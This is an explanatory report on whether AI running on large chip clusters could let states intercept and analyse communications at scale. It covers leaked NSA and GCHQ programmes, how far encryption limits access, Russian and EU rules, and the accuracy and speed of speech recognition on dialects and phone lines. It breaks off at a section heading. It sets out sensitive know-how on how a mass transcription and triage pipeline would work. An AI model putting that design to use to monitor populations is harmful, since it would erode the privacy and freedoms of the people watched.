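# Whether AI running on large chip clusters could let states intercept and analyse communications on a mass scale

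## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Signals intelligence is intelligence drawn from communications such as phone calls, emails, text messages and radio traffic. An agency can limit collection to what passes through a phone number or email address it has already chosen. It can also collect traffic in quantity from a cable, a network or a provider without first naming each person whose messages it takes, which is called bulk interception. With either method, agencies have for decades been able to collect more than they can analyse, because computers record calls and messages by the million but someone who knows the language has to listen to or read them.

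Staff at the US National Security Agency (NSA) complained in writing that it collected more than they could process. Kulman (2006), in *Dealing With a 'Tsunami' of Intercept*, an article from the NSA's internal newsletter that Edward Snowden later leaked, described analysts "drowning in a tsunami of intercept". Collection sites could find huge amounts of data, much of it unwanted, but could not send it all back for analysts to process. In the NSA's *Finding Nuggets — Quickly — in a Heap of Voice Collection* (2011), a colleague who had worked on Spanish-language intercepts and then in Afghanistan wrote that both missions had the same underlying problem: "not enough talented language analysts to process everything we collect".

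Better numbers are available for the FBI, and they come from investigations, where volumes ought to be easier to manage than in bulk interception. In 2009 the Justice Department's Inspector General reported that the bureau had not listened to 1.2 million of the 4.8 million hours of audio it had captured, according to the civil liberties site Privacy SOS. Talking Points Memo's *IG Report* gives the period as 2003 to 2008 for terrorism and espionage cases. The Department of Justice (2010) told Congress that the auditors had overstated the backlog by counting duplicates of recordings that linguists had already reviewed. It said the FBI had reviewed more than 99% of its counterterrorism audio. But it conceded that the bureau lacked the staff to review all its counterintelligence audio, which made up over 80% of what it recorded under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The bureau therefore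 chose whom to listen to by priority and archived the rest of the audio in case someone needed it later.

Many people now argue that AI ends this shortage. They say that speech recognition can turn calls into text, language models can analyse the text, and a state with enough AI chips can do both for a whole country's traffic. This argument combines several claims that need to be separated before anyone can test it.

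### Four steps

Monitoring communications involves at least four separate acts. Interception is getting a copy of the signal, and storage is keeping it. Machine analysis is using software to work out what the signal contains. Action is whatever the state then does, such as opening a case, stopping a traveller, closing an account or passing a report to a minister.

The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), written for the US intelligence agencies after the Snowden disclosures, divides the process into more steps. In its model, the NSA takes in signals, extracts items from them, filters the items, stores what remains, queries the store and passes the results on. The committee wrote that queries are often so narrow that "very little of the collected data is ever examined". A huge archive is therefore poor evidence that any person or machine understands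 what is in it.

The steps need not come in this order. The committee counted data as "collected" only once an agency had stored it for more than a few hours. By that definition, an agency whose software examined a call in transit and immediately discarded it would not have collected it. Kulman described early plans of this kind in 2006. The NSA was about to demonstrate software that identified the language of text traffic as fast as the line carried it, and it was studying ways to scan all voice traffic for key words before selecting any of it by phone number.

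### Surveillance and spying

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who teaches public policy at Harvard, uses the example of a private detective to simplify the argument about AI in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023). A detective hired to spy on you would bug your home, tap your phone and report your conversations. If the job were surveillance instead, the detective would report where you went, whom you talked to and what you bought.

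The internet made surveillance in this sense cheap, because phones, payment cards and apps produce the records as a by-product. Spying stayed expensive because someone still had to listen to tapped conversations and make sense of them, and this labour limited how much spying was possible. Schneier argues that AI removes this limit because it can summarise an hour-long meeting in a page or sort millions of conversations by topic, and a state can copy the software as often as it likes. He grants that the tools miss important things and get others wrong, but answers that people do too.

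For communications, his distinction is roughly the one intelligence agencies already make between metadata (who contacted whom, when, where and for how long) and content (what they said or wrote). Outside his argument, "surveillance" usually covers both.

*AI and Spying*, the later law-journal version of Schneier's argument, supports the point about labour by citing the legal scholar Gregory Brazeal, who treats its high cost as one factor that held the state back. But the history is more complicated, because machines had been helping human analysts handle more material for years. The US military's research agency, DARPA, has funded speech recognition since the early 1970s, as The Intercept (2015) reported. In 2006 the NSA had a system designed to index and tag a million voice recordings a day, and the NSA's *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now!* likened its word search to a "Google for Voice".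 The Justice Department's 2010 statement to Congress said that the FBI used automated tools to pick which electronic files its linguists should translate.

These tools handled meaning badly. A search for "explosive" finds the word in a film review but misses two people using "cake" as a code word for one. Schneier notes the same weakness in Chinese keyword censorship, which he calls coarse and easy to bypass. The new part of his claim is therefore about understanding, and others had made related points earlier. In 2015 Jennifer Granick, then civil liberties director at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, said that the economics of surveillance had "totally changed". As quoted in Stanford CIS's *How the NSA Converts Spoken Words Into Searchable Text*, she asked whether the government could briefly store all American phone calls, transcribe them and search the text. In *Ethical and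 social risks of harm from Language Models*, a catalogue of risks mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) wrote that sifting such data had "previously required millions of human analysts". They added that a language model could learn to pick out a given kind of text, such as political dissent, from only a few examples. They listed this as a risk they anticipated but had not observed.

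### Tokens, transformers and chips

A language model is a network trained on text to predict what comes next. It processes text in tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at about three quarters of a word, though the ratio differs in other languages. A ten-minute phone call at an ordinary 150 words a minute contains 1,500 words, or about 2,000 tokens.

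Today's language models are mostly transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The networks it replaced processed text in sequence, and the tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that each step needed the result of the one before. Such a network couldn't process the 2,000th token of a phone call until it had processed the first 1,999, and by then it had lost much of what came early on.

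A transformer takes in all the tokens together, each with a marker of its position. For each token, it then calculates how relevant each of the others is and blends in information from those that matter, an operation called attention. If a caller says "he can pick it up on Friday", attention lets the model connect "it" with a parcel someone mentioned five minutes earlier. *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024) describes the result as a representation of each token in its context, which a keyword search lacks.

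The model compares every position in a text with every other, so the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 2,000 tokens has 4 million such pairs and one of 20,000 tokens has 400 million. This growth applies only within a single text. A million separate short messages take about a million times as much computation as one, which suits intercepted traffic well. But a model that processes messages one at a time cannot detect that two strangers are discussing the same meeting unless another program first brings their messages together.

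Training an AI model means having it learn from huge datasets, and using the trained model on new material is called inference. Training is often the stage of building a model that needs the most computing, according to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that a US government commission wrote for Congress. An agency can avoid much of that work by running a model somebody else has trained, such as one published for download. But it must still run inference on every call and message it analyses.

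Inference has two phases. The model first reads the whole input in parallel, then writes its answer one token at a time, going back over everything so far for each new token. *AlignedServe* (2026), a paper on running models efficiently, reports that the reading phase can use as little as 1/200 of the computing resources of the writing phase when the server handles few requests at once. Asking a model to read a long call and answer "relevant" or "not relevant" therefore takes much less computing than asking it for a page of summary. The 1/200 ratio is too extreme to use for planning, though, because an agency processing a country's traffic would have its servers handle many requests at once.

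The chips matter for this parallel work because a graphics processing unit, or GPU, does far more calculations at once than an ordinary processor. A transformer gives a GPU plenty of parallel work when it reads a text, but much less when it writes. Servers make up for this by combining requests from many users in a single pass, as *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes. Intercepted messages would fill such batches easily. They also divide well among machines, because one chip can process a call without waiting for another chip to process a different one. Each request in progress takes up memory on the chip, which limits the batch size. *AlignedServe* notes that batches of hundreds usually need more memory than a GPU has.

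### The claim as a set of premises

With the parts apart, the claim that AI lets a state intercept and analyse communications on a mass scale comes down to five premises.

1. The state can obtain the traffic in readable form. Copying it is not enough if the sender's and recipient's devices hold the only keys, as they do with end-to-end encryption.
2. Machines can turn the traffic into usable information. For calls this means recognising speech first, in the languages and on the phone lines that people actually use.
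3. The state can afford to do it.
4. The state can get the chips. This is a separate matter from money, since a foreign government may refuse to let the chips be exported, or other buyers may have ordered them first.
5. The output is accurate enough for the state's purpose.

The last three words of the fifth premise matter because how accurate the analysis must be depends on its purpose. Weidinger and colleagues illustrate the risk with an invented request to flag any text that criticises the government. A government that wanted such a list to frighten people might not care much if some of the names were wrong, but a security service looking for four bombers in a population of 60 million, with a few dozen officers to follow up leads, would care very much.

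A premise can also fail in part. If half the traffic is unreadable, a state can still read the other half. Satisfying one premise can also make another harder to satisfy, because a larger model will often make fewer mistakes but needs more chips and money to process the same traffic.

All five concern what a state is able to do. Whether a capable state goes ahead also depends on the law and on the contracts under which companies supply models and computing. Those restraints can change while the technology stays the same, and outsiders may not find out. Granick asked in 2015 how anyone would know if the NSA changed its policy on transcribing calls.

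### A strong claim and a weak one

People who say that AI makes mass interception practical may mean either of two things. The strong claim is that a state can have every communication in a country read roughly as closely as an analyst would study a suspect's calls. Schneier comes close to this in his essay when he predicts that "you can know everything about what everybody is talking about".

The weak claim is that a state can screen all communications and closely read a small share of them. Software that needs little computing power checks each message and passes a small share to more capable software, which passes a smaller share to people. The NSA wanted to do this long before transformers. Picone (2006), in *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now! (conclusion)*, wrote that the agency aimed to "index, tag, and graph" all incoming intercept, so that one analyst could sort through millions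 of recordings a day and concentrate on the few that mattered. He expected the agency to collect orders of magnitude more without adding to its analysts' workload.

The NSA's own figures give an idea of how much it already narrowed down internet traffic before review. *The National Security Agency* (2013) put the internet's traffic at 1,826 petabytes a day, of which the agency "touches" about 1.6% and selects 0.025% of that for review. The selected data is one part in 4,000 of what the agency touched and 0.0004% of all traffic, or about 7 terabytes a day. (The agency printed 0.00004%, which is ten times too small.) These are shares of data volume, so they don't show what share of calls or messages the agency selected.

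Some kind of screening has therefore existed for a long time. Much of it relied on what Kulman called "externals", the details that come with a message, such as its channel and its start and stop times. Under the weak claim, software judges the content of everyone's messages, even if no person ever sees most of them.

The strong claim depends most on cost and chips, because reading everything closely requires running a capable model on every message. The weak claim requires a much smaller budget but relies heavily on the first, cheapest filter. If that filter wrongly passes over a call, the call won't be examined further unless the state has stored it and someone later returns to it with a different question.

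## What traffic a state can collect and read

Software can analyse everyone's messages only if the state has them in readable form. A state can tap cables, use equipment inside phone networks, order companies to hand messages over, obtain copies stored in the cloud, or break into devices. Agencies also buy data, mostly metadata, from commercial brokers. Most published figures on the scale of collection come from the Snowden documents and are more than ten years old. Encryption has spread since then, which greatly affects some of these methods but has little effect on others.

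### Taps on fibre cables

Most international traffic travels through fibre-optic cables. An agency that copies the traffic on a cable gets web browsing, emails, chats and internet calls, with both content and metadata wherever the traffic is unencrypted. States where many cables come ashore, and the allies they share the data with, are best placed to do this.

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, built a system called Tempora to hold cable traffic long enough for analysts to search it. According to an internal page that GCHQ updated in May 2012, the system discarded bulky traffic of little interest, such as peer-to-peer downloads, and kept about 30% of what each link carried. It stored content for three working days and metadata for 30 days. Over 300 GCHQ analysts and about 250 from the NSA could search this data.

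Tempora drew on 46 links of 10 gigabits a second. At full capacity, they would have carried about 5 petabytes a day, of which GCHQ would have kept 1.5. Links seldom run full, so the true volume was smaller. Five petabytes would have been 0.3% of the internet's daily traffic by the NSA's 2013 estimate. The Independent, summarising the Guardian's reports, said that GCHQ was handling 600 million "telephone events" a day and had tapped more than 200 cables.

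Analysts searched Tempora with XKEYSCORE, an NSA system that also ran at the NSA's own collection sites. *XKEYSCORE* (Marquis-Boire, Greenwald and Lee, 2015) reported that in 2008 the system had over 700 servers at about 150 sites around the world. It held at least 41 billion records for one 30-day period in 2012, according to *XKeyscore* (Greenwald, 2013). Because storage was limited, content usually lasted three to five days, and some sites took in more than 20 terabytes a day and could keep it for only 24 hours. The training material advised analysts to narrow a search with metadata first, because searching all the content would return too much to sift. The NSA told Greenwald that it used its capabilities only against legitimate foreign intelligence targets and could audit every search.

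A tap on the same cables would yield much less content today. In 2013 an analyst could read a person's Facebook chats by entering a username and a range of dates. Web services now encrypt most traffic between the user's device and their servers. Someone tapping the cable would see that a device had connected to Facebook, when it connected and how much data passed, but would need another way to read the messages.

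### Equipment inside phone networks

Ordinary phone calls and text messages (SMS) are much easier to read. A mobile phone encrypts its radio link to the nearest mast, but the network decrypts the call to pass it on, so the phone company can access the content as well as the metadata. Many states make phone companies install lawful-intercept equipment, which copies the calls of people named in a warrant. A government can intercept calls this way through any operator it licenses.

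The same equipment can record everyone. The best-documented example is SOMALGET, a family of NSA systems that covered two countries, the Bahamas and one whose name is blacked out in the published documents. According to an internal NSA memo that became public in 2014, SOMALGET forwarded the metadata of all calls in real time and stored their audio for nominally 30 days. An analyst who noticed something in the metadata could retrieve the recording of a call made weeks earlier, even if nobody had been watching that number at the time. The actual storage period varied with disk space, power and call volume.

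According to the memo, the database held roughly 5 billion "call events", and an NSA glossary published with the memo put the intake at over 100 million events a day. These figures cover both countries, and one call may produce several events, so neither figure is a count of calls in the Bahamas, which has only about 400,000 people.

The NSA gained access to another country's phone network through lawful-intercept arrangements for US drug investigations. According to the glossary, the host countries did not know that the NSA was collecting through these arrangements. Another NSA document says that MYSTIC, the wider programme to which SOMALGET belonged, was outwardly a commercial service for the phone companies. The Intercept (2014) reported that the Bahamian government asked Washington for an explanation after the disclosure.

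Elsewhere MYSTIC mostly took metadata. Statewatch's *Data Pirates of the Caribbean* quotes a combined population of more than 250 million for the countries MYSTIC covered. The glossary lists Kenya as a source of metadata "with the potential for content at a later date".

Russia's equivalent equipment, SORM, serves its own police and security services. The European Court of Human Rights found in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) that mobile operators had to install equipment giving these agencies direct access to every user's calls, without officials having to show the operator a court order. The rules also forbade the equipment from logging interceptions, so supervisors could not discover unlawful ones. The technical requirements the court describes include a database of "interception subjects", which officials manage from a remote terminal. This suggests that at least the version the court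 examined was built to intercept chosen people's communications rather than record everyone's.

Almost any government can therefore collect and read ordinary calls and SMS within its own territory. The NSA's SOMALGET programme showed that keeping the audio of every call is also practical, at least for a small country.

### Orders to companies and data in the cloud

A company that runs an email, chat or storage service can usually read what its users keep there, and a state with legal power over the company can order it to hand the data over. This avoids the need to break the encryption used on cables, because the company decrypts the traffic it receives. The United States benefits most, because many of the largest services are American.

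EFF, a US digital-rights group, describes two NSA programmes that collect from companies. "Upstream" takes communications from the networks that carry them, and "downstream", formerly called PRISM, takes them from internet services. Both start from selectors belonging to foreign targets, who numbered nearly 350,000 in 2025, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. The collection also brings in everyone who writes to those targets, but it is still much narrower than copying the contents of every account.

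Russian law goes further by requiring messaging services on a state register to store all users' messages and calls for six months and their metadata for a year, as the European Court of Human Rights explained in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). The services must also supply whatever is needed to decrypt the messages and give the security services round-the-clock remote access to the equipment. The rules require equipment that can deliver data either on request or automatically.

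In October 2026 Russia added Apple and Microsoft to its register of "organisers of information dissemination". Kommersant's *РКН внес Apple и Microsoft в реестр организаторов распространения информации* (2026) gives the storage period as six months, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Russia tightens control over foreign technology*, gives it as three years. The older rules had separate periods for content and metadata, which may explain the difference. Registration does not mean that either company has complied. If they refuse, Russia's main threat is to block their services.

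Messages sent through encrypted apps can still be exposed if a phone backs them up to a cloud service that holds the keys, as some phones may do. With Apple's Advanced Data Protection, the keys to iCloud backups are kept on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read the backups even if it receives a lawful order.

The British government objected to the feature and gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025. For almost two years ministers refused to confirm that the notice existed. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled against that secrecy on 19 November 2026, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), and the judges stated that the government had given Apple a notice. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin,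 2026) reported that they have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. They are due to hear that question in the first half of 2027. People outside Britain could still turn the feature on as of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

A government spokesperson told Martin that the state "never has direct access" to a company's systems or data. If that is right, the access Britain has secured is quite different from SORM, because Apple can again open British users' accounts but the government has to ask it to. The dispute is not evidence that GCHQ receives a copy of everyone's iCloud data.

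An agency can also use a commercial cloud to store communications it has intercepted by other means, as with Israel's archive of Palestinian calls, but that gives the agency no new access.

### Compromised devices

Messages have to be readable on the owner's phone, so anyone who controls the phone can read them too, however well the app protects them in transit. Controlling the phone also gives access to metadata, stored chats and whatever the user types. Any state that can develop or buy hacking tools can use this method.

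Marquis-Boire and colleagues list logged keystrokes among the data in XKEYSCORE and describe how the system supplied passwords to the NSA's hacking division. Jonathan Brossard, a security researcher, told them that breaking into a remote computer with XKEYSCORE's help took "minutes, if not seconds". But encryption makes a password useless to someone tapping the cable it crosses, and Marquis-Boire and colleagues note that encryption was less common in 2009, the date of the document describing this use.

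Hacking phones one by one doesn't amount to mass interception, since each attempt takes work and risks revealing the tool. An intrusion at a supplier can reach many more people. According to the same article, the NSA and GCHQ broke into the network of Gemalto, then the world's largest maker of SIM cards, to steal millions of the keys that protect mobile phone communications. The equivalent for an encrypted messaging app would be to tamper with the app or its updates. That could expose millions of users at once, but security researchers might notice.

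### What encryption removes

Whether a state can read a message depends on where the encryption ends. Here is what the companies involved can see, and therefore what a state can get from them:

| Traffic | The phone network or internet carrier | The company running the service |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phone calls and SMS | Content and metadata | Usually the same company |
| Webmail, social media and Telegram's default chats | Which service a device used, when, and how much data passed | Content and metadata |
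| End-to-end encrypted chats and calls | Which service a device used, when, and how much data passed | Some metadata, but no content |
| Cloud backups to which the storage company has the keys | Which service a device used, when, and how much data passed | Content and metadata |

When two people message each other on WhatsApp, both phones connect to WhatsApp's servers, so the metadata a state can collect from their carriers doesn't directly show that they are in touch. WhatsApp has to know where to deliver each message, so for a state that wants to map who talks to whom, the company's records are more useful than tapping a cable.

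There seems to be no reliable public figure for how much of the world's messaging is end-to-end encrypted. Counting the users of encrypted apps wouldn't provide one, because the same people also send emails and SMS, and some apps encrypt only part of their traffic end to end. WhatsApp and Signal encrypt personal chats this way by default, but Telegram users have to switch on a "secret chat", as the court noted in *Podchasov*. The share also varies by country, and a government can change it by blocking apps.

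Buying more GPUs does not help a state read messages encrypted with a sound cipher, because the only general method is to try keys until one works. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Even if a state had ten million GPUs and each could test a hundred billion keys a second, which is a generous assumption, finding one key would take about 5.4 trillion years on average, or 390 times the age of the universe. Doubling the number of chips would halve that time, but adding one bit to the key would cancel the gain, and many apps use 256-bit keys.

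A language model can't recover encrypted text by guessing, because well-encrypted data looks random without the key and contains no pattern to learn from. AI might help a state find a flaw in a cipher's design or an app's code, which would be a real threat to the systems with that flaw. But a cluster built to transcribe and summarise calls does not give the state a general ability to decrypt.

### Whether the gaps are large enough

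People who regard encryption as a hard limit can point to Russia's dispute with Telegram. In July 2017 Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) ordered the company to help it decrypt the messages of six suspects. Telegram refused, saying that the six used secret chats and that it could not comply without weakening the encryption for all users. A Moscow court fined the company, and another ordered internet providers to block the app. At the European Court of Human Rights, Russia did not dispute that a backdoor cannot be built for one user alone (EU Law Analysis, 2024). The court held that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate. The FSB had domestic law on its side and only six phone numbers to target, and more computing would not have helped it read the messages.

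Others argue that a state rarely has to defeat the encryption. It can target backups and devices, or store encrypted messages and hope to get the keys later. Storing encrypted messages is the weakest of these methods for reading a whole population's communications. Many apps keep changing their keys and delete the old ones, so seizing a phone next year won't unlock everything it sent this year. A large enough quantum computer might one day break the key exchange in older systems, but that is a different machine from a GPU cluster. Some apps are already adding protection against it.

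A more direct way is to have software examine messages on the phone before the app encrypts them, which exposes the content without breaking the encryption. The European Commission's 2022 proposal against child sexual abuse material, which critics call Chat Control, would have covered encrypted messages. According to a report quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025), the governments' negotiating position of November 2025 dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages. Opponents argued that the position would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily".

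The negotiations have since moved away from encrypted content. Meister (2026) reported in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that by June 2026 the governments wanted to let services choose to scan all users, while the European Parliament wanted compulsory scanning, limited to suspects. In July the EU again extended the temporary rules that allow voluntary scanning, this time until April 2028. Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that a sixth round of talks on the permanent law ended in September without agreement on private chats.

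As of 1 December, negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content from voluntary scanning, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They were still arguing over whether companies may scan for new abuse material and grooming, and whether a judge must approve the scanning. The governments' representatives were due to discuss a new mandate on 2 December, with further talks on 8 December. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against the plans, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a post by a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the plans.

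Detecting grooming matters most here because software has to interpret a conversation to do it, whereas it can find known images by comparing them with a list. If the EU allows companies to interpret everyone's unencrypted chats for child protection, they will be doing roughly what the weak claim describes, though on their own servers and with no general feed to an intelligence agency.

Russia has gone much further by replacing the encrypted apps. It blocked Signal in 2024 and WhatsApp in February 2026, and began mass blocking of Telegram in March 2026. Since September 2025, every smartphone sold there has had to come with Max, a messenger made by the Russian company VK. For *The Max Messenger* (2026), the research group InterSecLab spent nine weeks examining the Android version, capturing traffic inside the app before it was encrypted. Max has no end-to-end encryption in any mode, so VK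 can read every message on its servers, which also transcribe voice messages. According to the app's code, live call audio goes to a model on the phone that VK can replace without updating the app.

InterSecLab collected no evidence that VK or the state had used these features against any particular person. But the messages are readable, which is enough for the first premise. The state did not need to break anyone's encryption, and a model on users' phones could do some of the processing without the state's own chips.

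The two positions therefore apply to different states. An agency that wants to read a foreign population's WhatsApp messages cannot break the encryption with any number of chips, so it is limited to metadata, backups it can reach and a limited number of hacked devices. A government that can block foreign apps and push its own citizens onto one it chooses can regain access to most of the content, though probably not all. *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Ynetnews, reported that in June 2026 Russians were still reaching WhatsApp and Telegram through second phones and VPNs, which disguise where a connection leads. People with something to hide from the state have the most reason to use these workarounds, so the messages it still cannot read may include many of those it most wants to read.

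## How machines turn calls and messages into searchable information

Suppose an agency whose analysts work in English has collected a phone call and a text message. The call is a ten-minute conversation between two cousins in Tunis, who speak Tunisian Arabic and often switch to French. The text message is in English: "It's ready. Tell him to bring the van on Friday and leave the phones at home." The second premise holds only if software can turn items like these into something an analyst can search and use.

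The software would process the call in roughly this order:

1. Find the parts of the recording that contain speech and identify the language.
2. Transcribe the speech and work out who said each word.
3. Translate the transcript into English.
4. Extract names, places, dates and phone numbers.
5. Convert the text into numbers that allow search by meaning.
6. Have a small language model judge whether the call deserves more attention and, if it does, have a larger one summarise it.
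7. Link the call to a file on one or both cousins.

The text message needs no transcription or translation. If the software transcribes a word of the call incorrectly, the error will usually carry over into the translation, the search index and the file.

### Speed and accuracy in English

Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate (WER). They compare it with one that a person made and count the words the software got wrong (S), left out (D) and added (I), then divide by the number of words actually spoken (N):

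WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a caller says "bring the van on Friday" and the software writes "bring the man Friday", it gets one word wrong and leaves one out, so the word error rate is 2/5, or 40%. The rate can exceed 100% because words the software adds also count as errors. Every error counts the same, although mistaking "van" for "man" matters much more than losing "on".

The usual measure of transcription speed is the speed factor (RTFx), the length of the audio divided by the time taken to transcribe it. At an RTFx of 1,000, one chip transcribes 1,000 hours of recordings in an hour.

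*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful public comparison of speech-recognition systems. As of 27 March 2026, it covered 86 systems and 12 datasets, and the researchers ran the models on one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. On long English recordings, NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 had a word error rate of 10.7% and ran at 1,000 times real-time speed. OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 had an error rate of 11.2% and ran at 68.6 times real-time speed. At those speeds, a ten-minute call takes about 0.6 seconds of chip time with Parakeet and almost 9 seconds with Whisper. Some of the researchers work for NVIDIA, but the evaluation scripts are public.

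An agency can download both models and run them on its own machines. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 was the most accurate system on the long recordings, with an error rate of 7.3%, but it is a commercial service and the leaderboard doesn't list its speed.

These recordings, taken from company earnings calls, TED talks and interviews about regional speech, were easier to transcribe than most intercepted calls would be. The scoring also excluded punctuation and fillers such as "um". *Earnings25* (2026) also found that an earlier version of Parakeet was more accurate than an earlier version of Whisper on 498 hours of earnings calls, with word error rates of 10.8% and 14.0% respectively.

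### Why Parakeet is so much faster

Both models have an encoder, which turns sound into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which turns the vectors into text. Whisper's decoder is a transformer that writes one token at a time, each time using the encoded audio and the text so far. For a ten-minute call in English, the decoder runs about 2,000 times.

Parakeet has a much smaller decoder, called a token-and-duration transducer (TDT), that moves along the audio in short slices. An ordinary transducer checks every slice and often outputs a blank, because one sound can last for several slices. In an example from *Label-Looping* (2024), a paper on running such decoders efficiently, the output for the word "cat" is C, blank, blank, A, T, blank, blank. A TDT decoder also predicts how long each token lasts, so after the C it can jump straight to the A. *Efficient Sequence Transduction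 by Jointly Predicting Tokens and Durations* (2023), which introduced the design, reports that TDT decoders ran up to 2.82 times as fast as ordinary transducers with similar or better accuracy.

Skipping blanks explains only part of the fifteenfold gap. Parakeet is also a smaller model, with 600 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) against Whisper's 1.5 billion. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's report on the model, also states that Parakeet's type of encoder shortens the audio sequence eightfold at the start, to slices of 80 milliseconds. A ten-minute call becomes 7,500 slices, so attention has far fewer pairs to compare.

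NVIDIA's Canary 1B v2 is a better comparison for judging how the decoder affects speed, because it has the same type of encoder as Parakeet but a transformer decoder. On short English clips, Canary ran at 749 times real time and Parakeet at 3,330. Canary is the larger model, so even this gap isn't entirely due to the decoder.

Parakeet v3 handles only 25 European languages, so it cannot transcribe the call in Tunis. Meta's Omnilingual ASR covers more than 1,600 languages, but its most accurate version on the leaderboard ran at 66 times real time on the short English clips, a fiftieth of Parakeet's speed. An agency that assumes Parakeet's speed for every language will need far more chips than it expects.

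Speech models also sometimes invent text when nobody is speaking. To discourage this, Sekoyan and colleagues added 36,000 hours of audio without speech to the training data, paired with empty transcripts. *Sada-ASR* (Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the Dubai company EchoNova on its own Arabic recogniser, found that Whisper produced transcripts more than five times the correct length for 131 of 53,597 short clips, or about one in 400. But intercepted calls contain plenty of ringing, silence and hold music, and an analyst can't tell an invented sentence from a spoken one without going back to the audio.

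### Phone lines, dialects and mixed languages

A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, which makes some consonants hard to tell apart. *The Voice on the Line* (2026) simulated such a line and tested the speech-recognition model Parakeet v3 on six noisy calls. The model got 245 of the callers' words right at full quality and 220 over the simulated line, a loss of about 10%, though six calls are too few for a reliable estimate.

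Godambe, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible ASR*, used real customer-service calls from India, about 29 hours of them in the test set. For Arabic, Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues (2026), in *NADI 2026*, report on a competition in which teams transcribed dialects under conditions meant to resemble real use. Both groups ran Whisper Large v3 without adapting it to the speech in question, as did Khaled and colleagues, so it gives a common starting point:

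| Speech | Word errors, Whisper Large v3 | Word errors, best system tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 14.7% | 5.6% | Khaled and colleagues |
| Egyptian Arabic | 28.1% | 9.5% | Khaled and colleagues |
| Lebanese Arabic | 45.4% | 23.1% | Khaled and colleagues |
| Indian English, customer-service calls | 28.7% | 12.3% | Godambe and colleagues |
| Hindi, customer-service calls | 49.2% | 16.6% | Godambe and colleagues |
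| Tunisian Arabic mixed with French and English | 88.6% | 14.4% | Sullivan and colleagues |
| Arabic from six countries, dialect not stated | 57.9% | 44.2% | Sullivan and colleagues |
| Arabic dialects in very low-quality audio | 81.4% | 43.2% | Sullivan and colleagues |

The recordings and scoring rules differ between rows, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons down a column. EchoNova's system produced the best results for standard and Egyptian Arabic, on a test set the company compiled itself.

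A general model that works well in English can be useless on the call from Tunis, because an error rate of 88.6% leaves almost nothing to search. The best adapted system would get about 216 of the cousins' roughly 1,500 words wrong. But the Tunisian recordings came from talks and podcasts, and a phone line would cause more errors. The low-quality test probably overstates this effect, because the organisers removed all sound above 2,000 hertz. A fair guess for the cousins' call is an error rate between the 14% and 43% in the table.

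Godambe and colleagues show how to close much of the gap. They first trained a model on 100,000 hours of untranscribed customer-service calls, then refined it on 50 hours that people had transcribed. Two models then transcribed another 5,000 hours, and the researchers kept the recordings on which the two nearly agreed, which added 747 hours of English and 550 of Hindi to the training material. An intelligence agency with an archive of intercepted calls and a staff of linguists already has the recordings and transcribers this method needs. Public results for general models may therefore understate what an agency can do in the languages it cares most about.

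Such successes can be generalised only so far. *Arab Voices* (2026) compared 14 models and found that the lowest word error rate was about 10% for standard Arabic but more than 70% for each of two Iraqi dialects. *Almieyar* (2026) found differences of up to 16.8 points between dialects in the Maghrebi family, which includes Tunisian. Average performance on Arabic, or even on North African Arabic, is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will transcribe a particular call.

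Identifying the dialect first might help the software choose the right model, but this is difficult too. In the competition that Sullivan and colleagues describe, a baseline program identified dialects with 81% accuracy on recordings like those it had trained on and 29% on new kinds of recordings. The best entry reached 56%. None of the teams that transcribed mixed dialects tried to identify them first, and several relied on one model for everything.

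Switching between languages also causes transcription errors outside Arabic. Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji (2026), in *AfriSwitch*, collected speech from videos and podcasts in which people mix African languages with English. The best of five systems had an average word error rate of 35.9% across 12 languages, and no system got below 24% on any of them. The researchers told each system the main language of every clip, which an agency often wouldn't know. But the best system's previous version averaged 59.9%, so targeted training can bring large gains quickly.

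For rarer languages, the main obstacle is a lack of transcribed speech. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) reports that Meta's largest model had a character error rate below 10% in 236 of the 249 languages with more than 50 hours of training data, but in only 195 of the 546 with less than ten hours. Character error rate is a more lenient measure than word error rate. A state monitoring its own people can collect and transcribe more speech if it can find people who know the language.

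Some of the errors in these tests are harmless. Dialects of Arabic have no standard spelling, so the scoring can mark a word as wrong when a native speaker would accept it. Sullivan and colleagues found that ignoring one kind of spelling difference lowered the best Tunisian results by about 0.3 points, but they didn't measure the other kinds.

### Who said it, and what they meant

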